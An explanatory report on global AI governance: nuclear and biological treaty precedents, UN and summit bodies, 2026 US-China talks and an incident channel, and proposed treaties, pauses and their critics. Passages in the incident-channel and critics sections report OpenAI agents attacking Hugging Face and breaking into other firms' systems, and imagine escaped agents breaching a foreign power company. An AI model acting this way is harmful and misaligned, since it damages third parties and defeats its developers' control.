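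It is uncertain how much of the credit belongs to shared technology, because many countries also had an American or Soviet security guarantee. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a robust debate over whether the regime has done more harm than good, since help with peaceful technology can also bring a country closer to a weapon. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

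The treaty's failures fit the theory well. Iraq was a member, and inspectors regularly visited its declared sites, but they missed a large secret programme until after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq's declarations were accurate but left that programme out. The International Atomic Energy Agency then sought wider powers to look for undeclared sites. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. By then, punishment could do little to reverse what it had gained.

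The comparison with AI fails because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five powers keep their weapons and required other members to forgo them, whereas an AI agreement would have to restrain the two leaders themselves. Peaceful and military uses are also easier to separate in the nuclear case. Most power stations run on uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while weapons typically use about 90 per cent, so inspectors can measure the difference. In AI, the same skill at finding software flaws can be used to repair them or to attack.

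### The Biological Weapons Convention without verification

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but provided no inspectors. Harack and colleagues give two reasons why states accepted this. The great powers doubted that secret cheating would seriously threaten them, partly because they had nuclear weapons, and effective inspection would have exposed the biotechnology industry's trade secrets. Chemical weapons seemed more useful in war, and states spent decades working out verification before they agreed to ban them.

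The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect. If a state values next year at 0.9 of this year, a punishment 14 years away has only 0.23 of the weight of an immediate one (δᵏ = 0.23). An agreement with such slow detection survives only if states would gain very little by cheating.

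AI resembles biology in some ways that make agreements hard to verify: a small site can do dangerous work, the same equipment serves peaceful purposes, and companies have secrets to protect. But governments that regard AI as the key to future power will not dismiss hidden cheating as they did with biological weapons. Harack and colleagues expect them to demand strong verification before signing anything important, and note that on a pessimistic reading of history, states have never significantly restrained a major military technology that had no substitute.

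Unverified promises can still be useful where neither side expects to gain much by breaking them. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They arranged no inspections, but neither government had an obvious reason to want AI to make that decision.

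## Existing and proposed international bodies for AI

Presidents Biden and Xi did not set up an organisation to oversee their promise about nuclear weapons. Several international bodies now deal with AI more broadly. Most gather information or compare ways of testing models, and none can order a company or government to do anything.

| Body | Who takes part | Powers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts serving as individuals | Assesses research, makes no rules | A yearly report |
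| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, with companies, researchers and campaigners | Discussion only | Summaries by its chairs |
| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 experts, with advisers whom governments nominate | Assesses research, recommends no policies | A main report and shorter updates |
| AI summits | 28 countries and the EU in 2023, more than 80 countries in 2026 | Voluntary declarations | Joint statements and company promises |
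| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Government AI institutes, originally from nine countries and the EU | Shares methods, cannot demand access to models | Joint tests and guidance |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization | 29 countries at its launch, including China | Voluntary cooperation | Plans for sharing AI |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | The two governments | Talks and warnings | Statements by each side |

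### Two scientific reports

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel in August 2025, after the UN's High-level Advisory Body recommended one. Members serve for three years, and no country may have more than two. They report on AI's opportunities, effects and risks, but may not tell governments what to do, and their mandate excludes military AI. The Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States voted against, although two of the members are American.

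The panel reports to the Global Dialogue, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Participants in the Dialogue do not vote on rules. Its main value is that it lets countries without a frontier developer, which would share the harm from a serious accident, question countries that have one.

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the first AI summit in 2023, covers the risks of general-purpose AI. Its writers control the content, while advisers from about 30 countries, including China, comment on drafts. The United States declined to back the second edition, published in February 2026.

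A scientific assessment is close to a best-shot good, so a second one adds little if the first is thorough. There are still reasons to have both the Safety Report and the UN panel, because they cover different subjects and a government that distrusts one may accept the other. But they are less independent than they look. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and also co-chaired the UN panel, as Roytburg notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Both also rely mainly on what developers choose to publish, and neither could have demanded the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.

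### The summits and the testing institutes

At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Six months later, in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model they could not keep below those levels. This is the closest the summits have come to restraining AI companies, but each company sets its own limits and nobody has authority to check them.

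The summits' subject has since widened. The "AI Safety Summit" of 2023 became the "AI Action Summit" in Paris in 2025 and the "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi in 2026. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration. Both the United States and China endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which dealt largely with access to AI, skills and economic growth. Barrett's result about treaties would predict this, since it is easier to get many countries to sign a text that requires little of them. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

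The testing institutes do more technical work. They first met as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 and dropped "safety" from the name in December 2025. Members include Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In joint exercises, several institutes test the same models and compare results, which shows where differences in results come from the testing method rather than the model.

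Common testing methods are a coordination good. A developer would rather pass one test that ten countries accept than ten separate tests, so it has some reason to use a shared method voluntarily. The International Organization for Standardization supplies a similar good, and in December 2023 helped publish a voluntary standard for how organisations manage AI. The institutes in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes can test unreleased models only where a developer consents or a national law requires it. China is not among the network's founding members, so the United States and China, whose companies lead AI development, do not test models together through it.

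### China's cooperation organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025. China launched it a year later with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, according to Roytburg, and presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving control to a few American companies.

The good it promises is access to AI, which may conflict with limits on dangerous models. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council in September 2026 that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few leading models over open ones.

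Wider access can improve safety. Clement Delangue, head of Hugging Face, told the same meeting that when OpenAI's agents attacked his company that summer, his team tried to use closed American models for its defence, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. The team used an open Chinese model instead. His example supports giving defenders access to capable models, but it gives less support to sharing every model with everyone, because a developer could also have given a trusted defender access without the safeguards.

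The organisation could help its members adopt common safety standards if China wanted it to. Without the United States, it cannot arrange a slowdown between the two leading AI countries. Washington and Beijing would have to negotiate one directly, and their talks made more progress in 2026 than in the previous two years.

### The United States and China in 2026

The United States and China had held official talks on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes as a mismatch. According to the Asia Society, the talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

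Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to resume official talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May (Zhu, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, 2026). Xiao, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without such talks.

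By July the governments had announced few details. In Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, argues that the United States would benefit even from talks for their own sake. She says talks reveal where China is going with AI and where it has failed, and help Americans understand and even exploit its vulnerabilities. That gives Beijing as much reason to send officials who reveal very little as it gives Washington to attend.

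On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. According to Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Bessent announced afterwards that the two countries now had a dialogue on AI and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as part of trade consultations. The officials in charge also negotiate tariffs, so either side could easily make progress on AI depend on a concession on another issue.

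Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. On the morning of 24 September Trump wrote that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his administration's new term for AI, "exactly where it is", and added that this was China's position too. Xi, standing beside him hours later, spoke of managing AI for good and keeping it under human control. The summit ended with no formal agreement on AI, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* of talking, but both governments then published statements about the dialogue and the channel:

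| | White House | China's Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | Planned for November |
| Warnings | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication mechanism for AI-related incidents |

IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) provides the White House wording. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) gives the commitments in the Chinese statement, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) gives the name. The commitments in the White House and Chinese statements match closely. The White House also claimed that the leaders had chosen "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence",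 but the Chinese ministry still used "artificial intelligence".

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next exchange to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary listed neither subject. Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

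### What the November meeting produced

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. Three accounts of the result differ:

- In the official Chinese account, which Xiong (2026) edited as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* on the right course, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump called for stronger cooperation on superintelligence, along with energy and farm products.
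- Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
- Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

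None of these accounts mentions a separate session of the AI dialogue or a working incident channel. IANS had suggested in September that the promised "exchange" might just mean the leaders' own meeting. If so, the exchange took place on time and produced a principle about military AI, but no published text on testing or warnings. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

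The military principle goes beyond the 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent first applied it to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". Under the second, weaker wording, a general could approve an operation and leave the choice of each target to AI. The Chinese account contains only Xi's general call for human control. The principle would be harder to keep than the nuclear promise, since armies expect to gain from weapons that react faster than people, and Harack and colleagues found rules on AI in weapons especially hard to verify.

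### What an incident channel can do

About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. If a similar group escaped and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from American servers and might take it for an attack by the US government. They could learn from a quick call what had happened and which connections the company should block.

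Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two sides do not need to trust each other before setting up such a mechanism, as long as they accept that they share some vulnerabilities. In his view, named contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures would help each side establish facts and intentions early in a crisis.

How much a warning helps depends on who else might send one. Suppose that Beijing at first sees an even chance that the intrusion is deliberate. The United States would report 60 per cent of accidents in time, but would also send the same message as a cover story in 20 per cent of deliberate attacks. After a warning, the chance that the intrusion is deliberate is

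(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 25%

If no warning comes, the chance rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because Beijing now expects an innocent government to call. The channel can therefore make a misunderstanding worse when Washington is silent only because it does not yet know about the accident. If the United States reported every accident in time, this problem would not arise, and a warning would lower the chance to 17 per cent. A warning is also more convincing if an attacker would be unlikely to send it, for example because it arrives before the victim has noticed anything and contains enough detail to stop the intrusion.

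An AI developer usually learns of an accident before its government does. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plan left out private companies. Unless developers are required to alert their own governments quickly, officials will have little information to pass on.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the U.S.-China channel or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November the two governments had not announced who would staff it, according to EconoTimes. The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. A rule for AI could be just as specific, covering events such as an AI agent entering computers in the other country without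 permission.

Earlier direct lines between Washington and Beijing have not always worked. After American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. A government may also prefer to hide its own accident. The Soviet Union acknowledged the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 only after monitors in Sweden had detected radiation. States adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within months, but an accident involving an AI agent releases no radiation for other countries to detect, so a government that stays silent is more likely to escape notice.

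A channel for reporting incidents cannot limit development. Harjani expects little change in the competition, because companies on both sides will keep pressing for an advantage. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals pace each other only if each can see how fast the other is going, and incident reports reveal little about speed. Advance notice before large training runs would give each side some of the information it needs for pacing, but would leave both free to continue. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to similar notice in 1988, for launches of long-range ballistic missiles.

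### A framework convention with protocols

Dario Amodei addressed the Security Council on 23 September 2026. Roytburg reports that he proposed starting with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and a global alert system would follow.

In a framework convention, states first agree on aims, regular meetings and a small secretariat, and later add binding duties in separate protocols that each state can accept or refuse. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, proposed such a convention for AI in 2024, with protocols on sharing benefits, reducing global risks and making joint decisions.

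Separate protocols would let states adopt the rules they can agree on, whereas they may get none if they have to settle everything at once. Protocols could also have different members, which suits public goods that depend on different groups of states. For example, nearly every country with a capable developer might join a protocol on securing model weights, while the United States and China negotiated limits on frontier training.

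The ozone agreements are an encouraging precedent. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no limits on the harmful chemicals, but the Montreal Protocol added them two years later. The 1992 climate convention is a warning, because global emissions were still rising three decades later. Even two years could be too long for AI, since the whole takeoff period in Gan's race lasts 18 months.

The Council of Europe opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU have signed it. The convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It exempts national security and does not limit how powerful a model may be.

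### An international inspectorate

In May 2023 Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. The agency they proposed would cover only projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed their models.

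An international AI inspectorate would address each state's fear that a rival is cheating, but states would still have to agree on the rules it checked. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, 11 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it much of its present work. It can report violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes, but cannot punish them itself. An AI inspectorate would therefore work mostly by giving each country quick, credible information about what the other was doing.

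The UN's High-level Advisory Body considered an international AI agency in 2024 and did not recommend one at that stage. This made sense while there was no common rule for inspectors to enforce. The case for preparing an agency is stronger now, because the inspectors' tools would take years to develop, and a government that waited for a treaty before starting work on them would be unable to verify compliance.

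### A joint research laboratory

People who call for "a CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory, have at least two different institutions in mind. One would do only safety research. Lewis Ho and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, described such a project in 2023. Governments would pay for leading researchers and large amounts of computing power, and developers would give the researchers access to their models.

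The laboratory would supply safety methods that no company finds worth producing or publishing alone. It would not need worldwide membership, because a few rich states could fund it and publish the results for everyone. Ho and colleagues warned that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they can influence real models, and that companies might refuse to give it access because they want to protect their secrets. Some findings would also improve capabilities, so the members would have to decide what to keep from the public and from each other.

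Under other proposals, the joint laboratory would build frontier AI itself. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis suggested a "Multinational AGI Consortium" that would be the only organisation allowed to develop the most advanced systems. With no rivals, it could delay development until its safety work was ready. This would end the race if it worked, but states would still have to find secret projects elsewhere and agree on who controlled the laboratory's results.

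The United States made a similar offer for atomic energy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear activity, and the United States would have given up its bombs once controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first, and the plan failed. A joint AI laboratory would raise the same dispute, because the leader would have to hand over an advantage before it could be sure that others had stopped.

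### A treaty limiting dangerous development

A treaty could limit development without merging rival developers. MIRI's draft, the strictest detailed one, would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 20 times that many operations to train its 2023 model GPT-4, so the limit would rule out new models on the scale of those companies now sell.

This addresses the failure of restraint directly, and its low limit leaves room for algorithms to improve before a permitted training run becomes dangerous. It also demands the largest sacrifice. A government that thinks superintelligence is decades away, or that catastrophe is unlikely, would give up a great deal for a benefit it doubts.

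Otto Barten, who co-wrote the study of hidden chip sites, has proposed a conditional treaty that would require less of states at the start. They would agree now to halt dangerous training later if their AI institutes judged that developers were close to losing control. A government that expected no such danger could sign without expecting to have to stop training. Once the condition was met, however, the leading state would know how much it stood to lose by stopping and would have a reason to dispute the institutes' judgement. Signatories would therefore need to agree on the tests, and on who runs them, before anyone knew which country would be ahead.

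### Which goods have a supplier

Most of the bodies that include both the United States and China can only hold discussions or publish reports. China was not part of the institutes that can test models when they began, nor did the United States help start China's own organisation. Within the United States, the White House accord covers American companies' safeguards but does not limit how fast they develop AI. Some bodies therefore provide information and standards, though imperfectly, but no international body yet secures restraint.

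| Good | Main supplier in December 2026 | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | UN panel and International AI Safety Report | Companies' unpublished evidence |
| A forum for all states | UN Global Dialogue and the AI summits | Authority to make binding decisions |
| Common tests and technical standards | The network of institutes and the International Organization for Standardization | A duty to use them, and Chinese participation in joint tests |
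| Warnings of AI incidents | US-China channel, agreed in September | A published trigger, staff and a role for companies |
| Safety methods | Companies, universities and national institutes | Joint funding and a duty to share |
| Wider access to AI | Developers of open models, with China's organisation promising more | Chips, electricity and internet connections |
| Security of model weights | Companies and national governments | A common minimum standard |
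| Restraint in frontier development | None | A common rule and a way to verify it |

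## Could global governance do more harm than good?

If states agreed on a common rule for frontier development and inspectors caught anyone who broke it, some critics would like the result even less than the weak bodies that exist now. A bad national law mostly harms one country, and other countries can learn from it, but if a bad rule bound every country, none could try a different one and show that it works better.

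### A body that could stop AI projects anywhere

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also worked on the race model and the unilateralist's curse, warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that enforcing a pause could require a strong apparatus of control, which could push the world towards totalitarian rule. He adds that a tightly enforced international ban could become permanent, because no project elsewhere would pressure its members to reconsider. This could happen without ill will. If the people in charge are usually healthy and not very old, they will prefer to wait a few more decades, and their successors may prefer the same.

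One reply is to give the body a narrow mandate. It could count chips and inspect large training runs without any say over what people ask a model. Its authority could also expire every two years unless members renewed it, so a deadlock would end a pause instead of prolonging it. Bostrom accepts that more limited agreements might avoid some of the dangers. His example is a temporary halt to large training runs by the United States and China, with inspectors confirming that the biggest sites are idle.

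Members could also divide control of the body. Suppose three councils vote on each order to stop a project, and each has a 10 per cent chance of approving an abusive order and the same chance of rejecting a necessary one.

| Votes needed | Chance that an abusive order passes | Chance that a necessary order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One council decides alone | 10% | 10% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
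| All three | 0.1% | 27% |

Requiring two of three councils to agree makes both abuse and paralysis less likely than relying on one council, while requiring unanimity prevents abuse but causes frequent paralysis. These figures assume that the councils err independently, which they would not if one great power could pressure all of them. A body that needed both American and Chinese consent would be hard to turn against either country, but the two could still use it together against everyone else.

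The power to stop AI projects also exists without a global body. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*. Customers abroad lost access because of a decision by a government they could not vote out. A company or state that won a race to superintelligence might hold far more power than that, with fewer checks than a treaty body would have.

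The comparison favours a global body only while its inspections stay limited. Checking a few hundred large data centres would intrude on few people. But MIRI's draft agreement would monitor any group of more than 16 advanced chips, and the number that could safely go unmonitored would keep falling as algorithms improved. Bostrom's warning therefore applies much more strongly to a decades-long ban than to a short pause at the largest sites.

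### The American government's case

The US government makes a broader objection. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", as Axios (2025) reported. He also called existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

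In February, Kratsios (2026) argued in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that bureaucratic management in the name of safety makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyrannical control". He also argued that a focus on speculative risks entrenches incumbents and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. Because people's needs differ, he said, AI governance "must be local". But he did support national rules to protect children, workers and intellectual property.

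The argument for local control is strong where the effects are local. Parents and teachers in one country can judge a tutoring program better than an international committee can. The argument is much weaker for an AI agent that breaks into computers abroad, since the people it harms have no say over the rules where its developer works. American policy also reaches beyond the country's borders. CSIS describes an order on AI exports that aims for worldwide adoption of American technology, standards and governance models.

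The stated US position hardly changed during 2026. In a speech on 25 June, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, again rejected a global framework and instead proposed "innovation sovereignty", meaning that countries should aim to contribute to new breakthroughs rather than build every part of the supply chain themselves (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In late September the United States still opposed global controls, while China was open to oversight within the UN (The Irish Times, *Are global controls needed for AI?*, 2026). Gold pointed out that even Xi's position contrasted with Trump's (*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, 2026).

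The US government became more willing to deal with China directly. It agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel in September, and announced a principle on military AI in November. This is consistent with rejecting global governance, because a deal between two governments puts neither under a higher authority. The American objection therefore rules out a UN regulator much more clearly than a limit agreed with China, though the Trump administration has not proposed such a limit.

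### Who profits from a speed limit

Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings from the writer Cory Doctorow and the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent companies and their "rents", the extra profits that come from weak competition. Horowitz argued this in an essay on open-source AI, and his firm has a financial interest in the companies that would challenge the incumbents.

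In Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, Doctorow writes that he does not think AI is intelligent or that current techniques will make it so, and that worrying about intelligent AI is "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". If he is right, slowing down to prevent a superintelligence from escaping control would harm competition for no benefit. But OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July 2026, which did harm whether or not anyone would call them intelligent.

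Rules can protect incumbents in several ways, most simply by imposing a fixed cost. A $20 million safety licence would cost a company with $20 billion in revenue 0.1 per cent of that revenue, but it would cost a start-up with $50 million in revenue 40 per cent. Regulators can avoid this by requiring licences only for models trained with very large amounts of computing power.

The form of a speed limit also affects competition. Suppose that the leader trains its models with 100 units of computing power and a newcomer uses 20. If the rule lets each company increase its computing power by 50 per cent a year, they will reach 225 and 45 units after two years, and the leader will still have five times as much. If the rule instead sets a ceiling of 120 units, a newcomer that can triple its computing power each year will catch up within two years. A ceiling is fairer to competitors, but it also leaves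 more companies level at the frontier, which is dangerous in most of the race models. The rule would then have to limit other ways of racing, such as secret work on algorithms.

A common limit could also save incumbents money. Kratsios said that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. If all of them had to slow down, each could spend less without falling behind the others. Companies might therefore favour a slower pace than safety requires, which is a good reason to give them no vote on the limit. Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out this incentive because it assumes that development costs nothing.

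Regulators would depend on the leading companies for information about what their models can do, so the companies would keep some influence over the rules. A limit that raises the companies' profits may still be worth having if it prevents enough harm.

According to The AI Daily Brief, the policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that a global pacing body would fail to constrain China and leave the United States more vulnerable. This objection depends on China being able to evade the rules, so it is much weaker if inspectors can catch breaches.

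### What a year of delay costs

Even a fair rule that everyone followed could cause deaths by delaying useful technology. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a safe superintelligence could cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them.

His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching it now gives people a longer life on average than never launching it when

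(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97 per cent. But few supporters of a slowdown want to give up advanced AI forever. The more useful question is how long to wait while safety improves, which Bostrom also models.

Let P be the chance that a launch now would kill everyone. With 40 years left on average, about 2.5 per cent of people die in each year of waiting. Bostrom's formula implies that waiting a little longer is worthwhile when

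risk removed per year > 2.5% × (1 − P) − 0.07%

The first term on the right is the share of people who die while waiting but would have survived a launch. The 0.07 per cent, or 1/1,400, is a small allowance for the time that people live before the launch. If P is 20 per cent, the right-hand side is 1.9 per cent, so safety work justifies waiting if it removes three percentage points of risk a year but not if it removes one.

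The answer depends heavily on the benefits at stake. The next table shows how many percentage points of risk a year's delay must remove, first with smaller medical gains and then with a version of the formula that also counts people not yet born.

| Chance of catastrophe now | Life expectancy rises to 1,400 years | It rises to only 60 years | 1,400 years, with future generations worth nine times the present one |
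|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0.23 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 1.2 | None | 0.12 |

"None" means that waiting is better even if the risk never falls. With a risk of 20 per cent and safety work that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months if people could live for 1,400 years, and almost 11 years if they could live for only 60.

Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of the paper. His earlier work found that even very long delays could in theory be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk. But McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligence could reduce other existential risks, such as those from synthetic biology, so delay tends to lower the total risk only when the risk from AI is high compared with the others. If the other risks had a combined 0.1 per cent chance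 of ending humanity each year, and superintelligence would remove them, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by roughly 0.1 percentage points to keep total risk from rising.

The result also depends on how much people value distant years. In one table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the initial risk is 50 per cent and safety work removes 1 per cent of the remaining risk each year. The best choice is then to launch immediately if people don't discount future years, but to wait 29 years if they discount them at 3 per cent.

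Averages can also hide how people feel about gambling with their lives. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Accounting for this reluctance makes the best delays longer, though usually not by much. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and among the existing people whose interests the paper considers, calls its position abhorrent in present circumstances (Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*). A launch would impose the gamble on everyone, including those who would refuse it.

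Even on Bostrom's assumptions, some slowdowns are well worth the delay. The common rule in Gan's model removed an average of about 16 percentage points of risk for each year of delay, many times the reduction needed under Bostrom's formula. The dispute is therefore largely about how quickly extra time would make AI safer, which nobody can measure well.

The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects the fastest safety progress to come soon after developers have a system capable of AGI, because researchers can then test it directly. He favours moving quickly to that point and pausing briefly before full deployment, often for months or a few years. An earlier pause could exhaust public patience before the dangerous stage, or let chips and algorithms accumulate so that progress is more sudden when it resumes. If it exempted national security, it could also push the work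 into military programmes. Bostrom cautions that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but it does favour an agreement that states can start late and lift quickly over an open-ended ban.

### Countries without a frontier developer

Delay would harm some people more than others. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose. On average, people in poor countries are younger than people in rich ones but have fewer years left to live.

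This assumes the poor would get the benefits. Malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year, mostly in Africa, although doctors have had effective treatments for decades. A faster launch would help the poor much less if the system's owners charged high prices or if clinics could not deliver the new medicines.

Blomquist and colleagues raise a second concern about fairness, drawing on criticism of climate agreements. Global rules can impose the same duties on every country for a problem that a few created, and powerful states can weaken the parts that matter most to vulnerable ones. Poorer countries also cannot accept a promise of later abundance as a reason to ignore who benefits now. If they have no early role in making the rules, they may miss the near-term gains and be left out of the long-term decisions.

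A well-designed rule could avoid some of this. A limit on the largest training runs would leave a hospital in Kenya free to use any existing model, and few poor countries could afford a run large enough to reach the limit. Members could also guarantee other countries access to safe models and a share of the seats on the body that oversees those models. Kratsios instead offers poorer countries loans for American AI systems and volunteers to help install them. That would widen access but give these countries no say over risks that start in an American laboratory.

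The concern is hardest to answer for an agreement between the United States and China, the one most likely to restrain frontier AI development. Two governments can reach a deal more easily than 193, but the other 191 would also be affected by its mistakes. If the deal also restricted open models, many of those countries would lose models they already use. It would be fairer if it exempted existing models or gave other states a vote before it expanded.

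### When safety is everyone's task

Blomquist and colleagues warned that calling safety everyone's job could let the leading developers avoid responsibility for it. Companies might even spend less on safety research if they had to pay for it themselves but share the results.

Blomquist and colleagues suggest starting with local and national rules, which make it clear who must act. Nuclear safety developed this way. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the United States tightened its own rules, and those changes later contributed to international standards. Aviation and food safety followed similar paths.

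A treaty can assign specific duties. It could require developers to test their models, governments to inspect the developers, and an international body to check the governments. After a failure, everyone would know who had neglected which duty. But this works only once the treaty exists. Until then, a company can excuse inaction by saying that it is waiting for an international agreement, and that excuse sounds more convincing the more people insist that only a global solution will work.

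### Ostrom's case for many authorities

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying people who had solved collective action problems without a central authority. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, who had fought over the best sites. They agreed to draw lots for the sites each September and move to the next one every day, so that everyone got a turn at the good ones. Monitoring took almost no effort, because a fisher whose turn had come would notice anyone else in the spot.

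In a 2009 paper for the World Bank, Ostrom applied this thinking to climate change. She argued that a policy adopted only at the global level would probably not create enough trust among citizens and firms to work. She proposed a "polycentric" approach, in which cities, regions, countries and international bodies all act without waiting for one another. Many local efforts are worthwhile for their local benefits alone, since cutting coal use also cleans the local air. People can also learn which policies work by comparing different ones, which they couldn't do under a single global rule.

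The value of letting countries try different AI rules depends on how each country's results affect the others. Suppose that five countries' rules score 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9 for safety, and that a single negotiated rule would score 5. If the harm stays within each country and the others can copy what works, all five can eventually reach 9. If the least safe country determines everyone's risk, all five get 2 while the experiment lasts, and one serious failure could end it.

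| Danger | Do many authorities suit it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable AI in hospitals, schools and banks | Yes | Most of the harm is local, and others can copy good rules |
| Weak defences against cyberattacks | Mostly | Organisations can protect themselves, and repairs spread quickly |
| Poor methods for testing models | Mostly | Different teams catch each other's mistakes |
| Theft of frontier weights | Partly | Few countries hold the weights, but one careless holder may be enough |
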